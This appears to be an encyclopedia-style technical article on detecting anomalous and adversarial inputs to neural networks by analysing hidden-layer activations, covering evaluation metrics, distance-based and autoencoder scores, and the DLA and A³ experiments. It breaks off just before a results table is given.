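# Detecting anomalous inputs from all of a neural network's hidden activations

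## Anomalies, activations and the usual ways to score an input

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many intermediate calculations. Each of its units (neurons) produces a number called an activation. Activation analysis uses the activations from many or all layers together to judge whether an input is unlike the data the network learned from. The name comes from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for IT security, where Sperl and Böttinger (2020), in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, described activation analysis as a new research direction.

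Detecting anomalous inputs is useful because a network produces an output for them too. A classifier of handwritten digits returns a digit for any image of the right size, including a photograph of a shoe.

### How a network computes

Each layer takes the vector (list of numbers) from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a vector of offsets b, and passes every result through a fixed non-linear function σ. With hᵢ for the activations of layer i and x for the input:

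hᵢ = σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where h₀ = x

Training sets the weights and offsets, which then stay fixed, so the activations depend only on the input. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A toy network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, all offsets are zero, and the input is x = (1, 2). In the first layer, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the other computes half of x₁ + x₂, which is 1.5. So h₁ = (0, 1.5). In the second layer, one neuron adds those two activations and gets 1.5. The other doubles the first and subtracts the second, which gives −1.5, and the ReLU turns this into 0. So h₂ = (1.5, 0). The output layer computes a score (logit) for each class. Class A's score is twice the first activation, or 3, and class B's is the second activation, or 0. The softmax, the usual last step, raises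 e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives class A a probability of 95%.

A user of this network sees "A, 95%". The hidden activations are the list [(0, 1.5), (1.5, 0)], and for a network of L layers the list is [h₁, …, hL₋₁]. *A³* (Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger, 2020) feeds this list to a second network that scores the input. In real architectures the list is longer and more complicated. An image network typically produces a grid of activations for each feature it computes, and some researchers average each grid down to one number before using it. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer.

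### Kinds of unusual input

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is some low threshold. Nobody knows p⁺ for photographs or emails, so a detector has to estimate it from a trusted set, which is data its builders assume to be normal. Nobody specifies beforehand how an anomaly will differ, and the difference can be slight in the raw data. Ruff and colleagues note that, pixel by pixel, a dog may resemble a cat of similar colour and fur more closely than some cats resemble each other.

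An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Most OOD inputs are also anomalies, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input can be one without being the other. For example, a very rare breed of cat is an anomaly among cats even though the distribution has not shifted. OOD research also separates two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, as when a classifier trained on handwritten digits receives typed ones. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a cat–dog classifier receives an aeroplane, for which neither label is correct.

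An attacker creates an adversarial example by changing only the input to a network. Sperl and Böttinger define such examples by comparing a network f with a human judge H. If f and H classify an input x alike, then an altered input x′ is an adversarial example when ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for some small ε, H's answer stays the same, and f's answer changes to a wrong one. To create a backdoor, someone tampers with the training so that the model behaves differently whenever a chosen trigger is present, such as a small sticker in an image or a particular phrase in a text. If the phrase is an ordinary one, a reader would notice nothing odd about the input.

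### Measuring how well a score works

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. OOD papers often flip the sign, so that high scores indicate normal inputs. Suppose five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and three anomalies score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. There are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, and the anomaly scores higher in all of them except one, where it scores 0.5 and the normal input scores 0.7, so AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

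Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at each anomaly when inputs are ranked from highest to lowest score. The precision at an anomaly is the share of anomalies among the inputs ranked at or above it. If the only three anomalies rank first, second and fourth, the precision values are 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is about 0.92.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%, and its value here depends on which class counts as positive. If anomalies are the positives, the threshold has to drop to 0.5 to catch all three, and the detector then wrongly flags one of the five normal inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. Li and colleagues, like many OOD researchers, treat normal inputs as the positives. The detector must then accept at least 95% of normal inputs, which here means all five, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies it also accepts, which is one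 in three, or 33%.

Now make anomalies rarer by copying each normal input ten times.

| Measure | 5 normal inputs | 50 normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AP | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| AP of random guessing (approx.) | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| FPR95, anomalies as positives | 20% | 20% |
| FPR95, normal inputs as positives | 33% | 33% |

Changing the share of anomalies in the test set changes AP but not AUROC, so an AP figure means little unless that share is known. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports a score for spotting a digit classifier's mistakes that had an AUROC of 97%. The area under its precision–recall curve, which AP estimates, was only 48%, because the classifier got just 1.7% of the test images wrong. That is still far above the roughly 1.7% expected from guessing.

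### The top class probability

Output scores use only the network's final output. The simplest is the probability of the predicted class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The lower this probability, the more suspect the input. This assumes that a classifier tends to give its predicted class a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar.

The probabilities are misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, the average top probability was 91%. But real digits mostly received even higher probabilities, so ranking inputs by top probability still separated digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%. The score worked less well on harder comparisons. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC on weblog text was 61%.

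Li and colleagues argue that the top probability is flawed in principle because it measures uncertainty about which known label fits, rather than uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Some normal images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show several objects at once, so a classifier is rightly unsure of the label. Conversely, an OOD input can share the features that separate one known class from another. In their tests of 14 image models, output scores had an average FPR95 above 60%, so most OOD images passed as normal. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on its own test data, but still had an FPR95 above 90% on two other sentence-pair datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the top probability remains competitive with more elaborate scores on standard benchmarks.

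### Reconstruction error

The other usual score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which doesn't require classes. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a small code and then rebuilds the input from it. If x̂ is the rebuilt copy of an input x, the score is ‖x − x̂‖², or its average over the input's components. Because the code is small, the autoencoder has to use regularities in the normal data. Anomalies break those regularities, so the autoencoder is assumed to rebuild them poorly.

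However, training lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error on normal data without doing anything to keep it high on other inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows the problem with points on a line. If every normal input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), an autoencoder can copy normal data perfectly by storing one number and writing it out twice. It will then also copy (1000, 1000) perfectly, however far that is from the training data.

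They found the same thing with images. After training an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, they searched its code space and produced an image that resembled none of the three. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. They had searched for such an image deliberately, and they report that whether the failure occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. The result therefore shows that blind spots can exist, but not how often ordinary anomalies fall into them. Practitioners who have only normal data have no accurate way to tell whether a given autoencoder will fail on future inputs.

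Reconstruction error can also fail in the opposite direction. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder with too little capacity drops real variation among normal inputs, which then look anomalous. The paper's most extreme case is a variational autoencoder, a type that adds randomness to the code and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. This one lost fine detail, so it copied heavily blurred photographs better than sharp ones (37.0 against 27.6 decibels, where higher means a closer copy). Its average AUROC across seven blur settings was 0.13, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would have made it a decent blur detector, but only someone who already knew the anomalies were blurred could have known to do that.

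### Distance from normal activations

The top probability and reconstruction error, which compares an autoencoder's input with its output, both ignore the hidden layers. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors, 17 of which use hidden-layer activations. The best known of these uses the Mahalanobis distance.

Let μ be the mean activation vector over the trusted set and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The distance of a new activation vector h is

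D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where normal data varies a lot. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. Each neuron is only two standard deviations from its mean at both points, but the second point is much more anomalous because the neurons deviate in opposite directions. For classifiers, researchers usually compute one mean per class with a shared Σ and take the distance to the nearest class mean.

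Because the Mahalanobis distance scales down differences along high-variance directions, an anomaly that differs from normal data along such a direction gets a small distance, even if the difference is obvious to the eye. Anthony and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis detector on a skin-lesion classifier was much better at catching images with red ink marks than with black ones, even though black differs more from the reddish colour of the lesions. They attribute this to colour differences falling along high-variance directions of the activations.

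### What the detector gets to learn from

Results also depend on the training data, and three conditions are common. The detector may learn from normal data only, from normal data plus a few labelled anomalies, or from contaminated data, in which a fraction η of the supposedly normal examples are unnoticed anomalies. If η is 1%, a set of 10,000 examples contains about 100 anomalies, and the detector learns to treat them as normal. According to Ruff and colleagues, data that is certain to be clean is rather rare in practice.

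Papers use the term "semi-supervised" so differently that it is nearly useless for identifying which condition applies. Bouman and Heskes use it for training on normal data only. Ruff and colleagues call that usage confusing and reserve the term for a mix of unlabelled data and some labelled examples. *RoSAS* (2023) uses it for dozens of labelled anomalies alongside unlabelled data that contains other anomalies, which combines the second and third conditions. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger apply it to any knowledge of labels, even just the assumption that the training data is normal. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text, classifies the normal-only condition as novelty detection instead.

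A method described as using "normal data only" may still use anomalies to select a model. In their standard benchmark tests, Yamaç and colleagues trained only on normal data but used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which saved version of each model to keep. A user without anomalies could not repeat that step.

### From testing networks to reading their activations

The idea of treating activations as evidence about an input grew out of software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed in *DeepXplore* that code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, because a network's rules are in its weights rather than in its code. For most of the networks they tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer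 than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore instead proposed neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. In its illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so the coverage is 5/8. The same toy network has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". Few test images activate both strongly, so if the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, ordinary testing will probably never reveal it. DeepXplore therefore alters inputs to activate neurons that earlier tests did not, while looking for cases where similar networks give different outputs.

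Later work made the measure finer. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria. One of them, neuron boundary coverage, counts the neurons whose activations during a test fall outside their range on the training data. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites doubts that raising coverage produces useful tests.

Those doubts concern how to choose a set of tests. The Fraunhofer researchers reversed the logic of the clown example by taking a single input and checking whether its activations resemble any that normal inputs cause. They also kept the activation values themselves, whereas basic neuron coverage records only whether each neuron crossed a threshold.

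## Why hidden layers might show what the output misses

In the first preprint of *A³*, Sperl and colleagues objected that reconstruction error relies on "a single quantity derived from the output". They proposed "incorporating the entire context of the model" by reading its hidden activations. They hypothesised that a network produces recognisably different activations for classes missing from its training data.

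The preprint's comparison with reconstruction error could not isolate the benefit of hidden layers, because the detector that used them also learned from 200 labelled anomalies. An autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't use labels. This section therefore considers what theory alone gives reason to expect.

### The output cannot hold more than the layers before it

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let Y record whether an input x is normal or anomalous, and let the mutual information I(x; Y) measure how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function t, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it,

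I(t(x); Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

In a plain network each layer is a function of the layer before, so

I(output; Y) ≤ I(hL₋₁; Y) ≤ … ≤ I(h₁; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

In the toy network from the previous section, two inputs can produce the same output probabilities but different hidden activations. The input (1, 2) gave the hidden activations [(0, 1.5), (1.5, 0)], class scores of 3 and 0, and the output "A, 95%". The input (1.75, 0.25) gives [(1.5, 1), (2.5, 2)] and class scores of 5 and 2. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the output is again "A, 95%". If only the first input is typical of the trusted set, a detector could distinguish the second from it using the activations of either hidden layer, but not using the output probabilities.

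The same inequality limits what hidden layers can reveal. The inputs (−10, 13) and (1, 2) are very different, but they produce exactly the same activations in both layers, because the ReLU turns x₁ − x₂ into 0 for both and their sums are equal. No analysis of the activations could distinguish them. Every later layer is a function of h₁, so all the activations together hold exactly as much information as h₁ alone. A detector with unlimited data and computing power would lose nothing by ignoring the network and working on x directly. If reading all the layers helps, it must be because they make the information easier to use.

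### Information that a limited detector can use

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other, but the plain text is far more useful to any real reader.

To measure this, they first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss (negative log-likelihood) that any predictor in V achieves when it uses X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

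I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information equals mutual information if V, the family of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. For smaller families, computation can increase V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because a computed feature creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

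Two hidden neurons can be enough for a linear rule to detect anomalies that it would miss on the raw input. Suppose normal inputs lie close to the line x₁ = x₂, with anomalies well away from it on both sides. No linear rule on the raw input separates the two groups, because the normal inputs lie between the anomalies. Let one neuron compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their activations sum to |x₁ − x₂|, so a linear rule that flags large sums works well.

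However, training is not guaranteed to produce such neurons. A classifier learns to separate its own classes, and its layers may make anomalies easier or harder to find. We can't determine which in advance by measuring V-information, because estimating it requires examples of anomalies as well as normal inputs.

### How a classifier discards evidence

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces one loss of information to a classifier's last step, which multiplies the N activations of the last hidden layer by weights to get C class scores. If N is larger than C, the activations can change in at least N − C independent directions without changing any score. These directions span the null space. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer and 1,000 classes on the standard ImageNet task, so it has at least 1,048 such directions. If an anomalous input's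 activations differ from a normal input's only along these directions, both inputs get the same output.

One score measures how much of an activation vector lies in the null space. On an ImageNet classifier, it detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the output scores in the same comparison. It did worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the score ignores which known class an image resembles. Their own ViM score combines unusual hidden activations with the class scores. Its average AUROC on four OOD datasets was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best other method. The class scores contain no information that the last hidden layer lacks, so they must help by making that information easier to use.

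Earlier layers can lose information too. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that any weight matrix whose output vector has fewer entries than its input vector has a null space. The part of the input vector in that null space has no effect on later layers, which is a reason to read activations at several depths.

A network can also give anomalies nearly the same activations as normal data, a failure known as feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed among the points of one class. Any distance-based score computed from those activations would rate that point as normal.

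They also compared networks with and without a constraint that roughly preserves distances between inputs. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers. Without the constraint, one detector's AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, even though the network classified the CIFAR-10 images with 93.6% accuracy. With the constraint, the AUROC was 0.959. A related detector improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not be the only cause of these improvements.

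Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that narrow training data makes such losses more likely. If a disease classifier learns only from X-rays, the features that identify an image as an X-ray don't help it predict the disease, because every training image has them. Yang and colleagues prove that a representation which keeps only the information needed to predict the labels holds none about these domain features. They give the example of a classifier that calls Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because it ignores his colour. The proof assumes complete compression, which real training may not reach. Still, they report an FPR95 of 53% when models trained on medical images had to detect handwritten digits as anomalous.

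In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured how far the compression goes. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight narrow datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples. In six of them, normal activations in the last hidden layer varied mainly along about as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048. But the layer still held evidence of anomalies, because in 28 of 30 data splits from those six datasets, OOD images had larger components outside the main directions than normal images did.

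The Mahalanobis distance should amplify such small deviations, because it divides by the variance in each direction. But researchers often add a constant λ to the variances so that they can invert Σ reliably, and this limits the amplification. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction and an anomaly deviates by 0.05. Without λ, the deviation contributes 0.05²/0.01² = 25 to the squared distance. With λ = 0.01, it contributes only about 0.25.

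Earlier layers come before much of this compression, so they are a natural place to look. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), classifiers built on the best intermediate layer generally labelled shifted inputs more accurately than classifiers built on the last layer, across six datasets. This offers some indirect support, but the task came with labelled examples, and a layer that helps to label a shifted input may not help to flag it as anomalous.

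Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared layers of an image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that packed each class into a tighter cluster were better at detecting OOD images (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, which makes anomalies easier to detect if they land there but harder if the network maps them into a cluster. The training data may explain why these results differ from those of Yang and colleagues, since ImageNet covers many kinds of picture. Compression near the output therefore doesn't by itself make earlier layers better for detecting anomalies.

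### Language models keep the information

For language models, the information may not disappear at all. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if training starts from random weights, then with probability one, different prompts give different activation vectors at the last token of the final layer. The proof needs smooth activation functions, which rules out the ReLU, and rounding could in principle create exceptions, but the researchers found none in billions of comparisons on six language models.

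The output can retain this information too. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), the full list of next-token probabilities determines the final hidden vector up to a linear transformation. A score based only on the top probability can miss information that the output contains, because it ignores the rest of the list.

This information can be hard to use. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers a prompt by reading the activations at every position of one layer and trying tokens at each position in turn until the activations match. They leave for future work an efficient method that uses only the final vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also identifies efficient computation as the difficulty. The theorem is also not enough for anomaly detection, because it guarantees that two prompts have different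 activations, but not that a strange prompt's activations lie far from those of ordinary prompts.

### Why reconstruction error is a separate case

Reconstruction error depends on the input as well as the output, so the data-processing inequality does not determine whether hidden layers detect anomalies better than reconstruction error does.

Suppose an autoencoder projects every point onto the line x₁ = x₂, and the normal points lie on that line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The autoencoder's code is the position along the line, (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

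| Input | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal points | 0 to 1.41 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 7.07 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The autoencoder copies (5, 5) perfectly, so reconstruction error misses it, but its code is far outside the normal range. The point (1, 0) has a large reconstruction error but an ordinary code, so checking only the code would miss it.

The point (1, 0) has the same code as (0.5, 0.5), a normal point, so everything the autoencoder computes after the code is also the same. A detector that reads only the code and later layers can't separate them. The detector proposed in *Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) has this limit because it reads the activations of the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds the input. A detector that also reads the layers before the code doesn't have this limit, provided the first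 layer preserves the input, because it can compare what went into the code with what came out. In principle the first layer alone would be enough, but the detector would have to learn to repeat the rest of the autoencoder's computation.

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) added the Mahalanobis distance of an autoencoder's code to its reconstruction error and tested the combination on handwritten digits. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit and treated the other digits as anomalies. With 2s as the normal digit and a code of 16 numbers, adding the distance cut FPR95 from 100% to 26%. It helped in most cases, but with 5s as the normal digit and a code of two numbers, FPR95 rose from 27% to 66%.

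*RaPP*, by Shim, Lim and colleagues, uses the hidden layers in another way. It feeds the autoencoder's copy back in and compares the copy's activations with those of the original input. This method cannot catch (5, 5), because a copy identical to the input produces identical activations.

Distances between codes can also miss anomalies. If the normal points formed two clusters, around (0, 0) and (1, 1), then (0.5, 0.5) would be an anomaly with zero reconstruction error and a code at the normal mean. Bouman and Heskes found something similar in an autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s and 1s. They generated an image mixing both digits from the region where the two digits' codes met. Its error was 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image. They caution that distances in code space don't always work in practice.

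### What extra activations cost

Adding layers also adds noise. Suppose a detector reads d independent activations, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of their squares. For normal inputs it has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). An anomaly that shifts the activation vector by a length δ raises the mean by δ², so the gap between anomalies and normal inputs, in standard deviations of the normal scores, is

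δ²/√(2d)

If the total shift δ stays the same while the detector reads more activations, the gap shrinks. If instead every activation shifts by the same amount, δ² grows in proportion to d and the gap grows with √d.

| Activations read (d) | Gap if the total shift is always 5 | Gap if each activation shifts by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 5.6 |

A gap of 0.56 at d = 1,000 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. The anomaly is as unusual as it was at d = 10, but the random variation of the other activations obscures it.

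The problem arises because the direction of the shift is unknown. If it were known, a detector could measure the activations along that direction only, and the gap would be 5 standard deviations at any d. A detector can learn such directions from labelled anomalies, but a new type of anomaly may shift the activations in a different direction.

### When reading every layer should help

The same formula gives a rough condition for when pooling layers helps. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal size. Pooling them multiplies d by ten and the noise by √10, or about 3.2. Pooling therefore beats the best single layer only if the total δ² is more than about 3.2 times that layer's own, so the other nine layers must contribute, on average, at least 24% as much as the best one.

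Pooling beats a blindly chosen layer much more easily. Wherever the shift occurs, the pooled gap is √10 times the average single-layer gap. Blind choice is a realistic comparison because someone with only normal data can't test which layer is best, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found no set of layers that worked well across different kinds of shift. So the theoretical case for reading every layer is strongest when many layers respond to anomalies and nobody knows where they will show up, and weakest when one known layer carries most of the signal.

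Combining information from several layers can make detection worse. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined a score from every layer and got worse average results than with the output alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that intermediate layers sometimes made a Mahalanobis-type score worse.

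The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that activations are independent and have known variances. Each layer is computed from the one before, so real activations are heavily correlated and the detector has to estimate those correlations. For 1,000 activations, Σ has 500,500 distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse if the trusted set contains 1,000 inputs or fewer. Scoring each layer separately requires smaller matrices but increases the total false alarm rate. If ten independent layer scores each flag 1% of normal inputs, a detector that responds to any of them flags 9.6% of normal inputs.

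## Experiments with a second network trained on the activations

Researchers can train a second neural network on the activations to separate normal inputs from anomalous ones, instead of estimating the correlations that a Mahalanobis distance requires. This alarm network can learn which combinations of activations matter, but training it requires examples of both kinds of input. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC first tried the idea on adversarial examples, because anyone with access to a network can produce as many of those as they like.

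### Detecting adversarial examples

In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) created adversarial examples for a trained classifier, the target network. They ran these and ordinary images through it and recorded the activations of its dense layers, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before. They joined each image's activations into one list, labelled it benign or adversarial, and trained an alarm network with five hidden layers to predict the label. The target network's weights stayed fixed, so its accuracy didn't change.

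They measured each alarm network by its F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) with recall R (the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The main tests ran five attack methods against four classifiers, two for MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and two for CIFAR-10. With a separate alarm network for each attack, F1 was between 0.975 and 0.993 on MNIST but only between 0.73 and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so the lower CIFAR-10 scores are poor.

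The two lowest were for the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), whose changes to an image are usually too small to see. According to Sperl's doctoral thesis, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023), the alarm network for one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers missed 32% of C&W examples and wrongly flagged 26% of normal images. The 2019 preprint concluded that the detectors were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss an attack. The thesis reports the opposite for CIFAR-10, where the detectors missed 21% of attacks and flagged 14% of normal images on average.

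A defender can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the researchers also tested each alarm network on attacks that were not in its training data. The table shows some of the F1 scores for one classifier per data set. FGSM changes all pixels in a single step that increases the classifier's error, and PGD does much the same in many small steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
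|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | C&W | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| C&W | C&W | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| C&W | FGSM | 0.94 | 0.68 |

Training on FGSM was enough to catch PGD, which is closely related, but not C&W. Sperl and colleagues concluded that their method would most likely detect future attacks. That seems too optimistic for attacks as different from the training examples as C&W is from FGSM.

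To check whether the alarm networks were merely detecting noise, they added harmless noise of the same size to normal images. F1 for FGSM on MNIST fell from 0.99 to 0.90, so noise explains only part of the result. They also tried and failed to train an alarm network to spot normal images that the target network misclassified. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the attack, and not just about whether the classifier has made a mistake. The method also worked on altered film reviews (F1 of 0.96) and, less well, on altered speech recordings (0.82).

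Attacks designed to fool the alarm network as well as the target network usually succeeded, although they had to change the images more.

In a later thesis, Sperl compared DLA with other detectors, using AUROC instead of F1. DLA detected C&W on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. An AUROC that high usually allows an F1 of about 0.9 on a balanced test set, much better than the F1 of 0.73 from 2019. Sperl describes the test set-ups as nearly identical, which suggests that details of the attack or the training matter a lot. One possible cause of the lower 2019 score is underfitting, where a network fails to learn even its training data well. According to the 2019 preprint, some of its alarm networks had this problem.

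The thesis also tests a variant, DA3G, that feeds the alarm network gradients instead of activations. These gradients measure how sensitive the target network's error is to small changes. DA3G was about as good as DLA at detecting attacks it had trained on. But when Sperl trained it on C&W and another attack, DeepFool, its AUROC on PGD was between 0.45 and 0.66 across six target networks (0.5 is chance). Adding PGD to the training data raised this to at least 0.92. With both activations and gradients, an alarm network's ability to detect unfamiliar attacks depended heavily on its training examples.

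The DLA experiments provide little evidence about whether reading many layers helps, because the target networks have few dense layers, and these sit near the output. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers has a single hidden dense layer of 512 neurons, and DLA doesn't use the four convolutional layers before it.

### Adapting the method to anomalies

Real anomalies are much scarcer than adversarial examples. A bank may know of a few hundred frauds among hundreds of thousands of payments, and the next fraud may not resemble any of them. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020), in *A³*, therefore added a third component, the anomaly network, which supplies artificial anomalies. In their main experiments this is just a random number generator. The alarm network now receives the activations of every hidden layer:

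alarm network: [h₁(x), …, hL₋₁(x)] → ŷ, where ŷ is between 0 (normal) and 1 (anomalous)

Let y be the true label of a training input x, and let x̄ be an artificial anomaly. Training minimises

ℓ(y, ŷ(x)) + λ · ℓ(1, ŷ(x̄)), where ℓ(y, ŷ) = −y ln ŷ − (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)

The first term penalises wrong scores for real inputs, and the second penalises low scores for artificial anomalies. The researchers gave both terms equal weight by setting λ to 1.

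For example, a card payment's record consists of about 30 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target network is an autoencoder that has already learned to copy normal payments, and its weights are now frozen. Its hidden layers have 50, 25, 10, 5, 10, 25 and 50 neurons, so the payment produces 175 activations. The alarm network turns these into a score, say 0.2. The payment is normal (y = 0), so the first term of the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

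Next, the anomaly network generates a list of random numbers as long as the payment record. The autoencoder processes this list too, and the alarm network gives the resulting activations a score of, say, 0.6. The correct score is 1, so the second term is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Training adjusts the alarm network's weights to reduce the sum of the two terms, 0.73. If the payment had been a known fraud, y would have been 1 and the first term would have been −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

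After training, the anomaly network is no longer needed. A new payment passes through the autoencoder, the alarm network scores the resulting 175 activations, and the bank investigates if the score is above a threshold. The bank does not check how well the autoencoder copied the payment.

A simple case shows why the noise can help. Suppose each input is a single number, normal inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and all the labelled anomalies are near 0.9. The alarm network can fit these examples perfectly by flagging everything above 0.75, but it would then accept 0.1 as normal. The noise in A³ follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so 46% of it falls below 0.4. Training on it forces the alarm network to flag low values too.

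Noise is less informative when inputs have many components. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 784 random values look like television static. About 62% of them lie outside the range of real pixels, which is 0 to 1. A network could learn to separate static from digits without learning anything that helps it separate familiar digits from unfamiliar ones.

### Results with 100 labelled anomalies

The researchers used five data sets:

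- MNIST
- EMNIST, from which they took handwritten letters
- NSL-KDD, which has about 150,000 records of network traffic
- CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger traffic collection, of which they used about five million records
- a set of about 285,000 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent

In most experiments the target network was an autoencoder trained on normal data. When letters were the anomalies, it was an ordinary digit classifier. The alarm network learned from all the normal training data, 100 labelled anomalies and the noise.

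They compared A³ with several detectors, including the reconstruction error of the same autoencoders and DevNet, a network that reads the raw input and also learns from labelled anomalies. DevNet is trained to keep the scores of normal inputs close to a reference distribution and push the scores of labelled anomalies at least a set distance away. The table gives the AUROC in seven of the 17 experiments.

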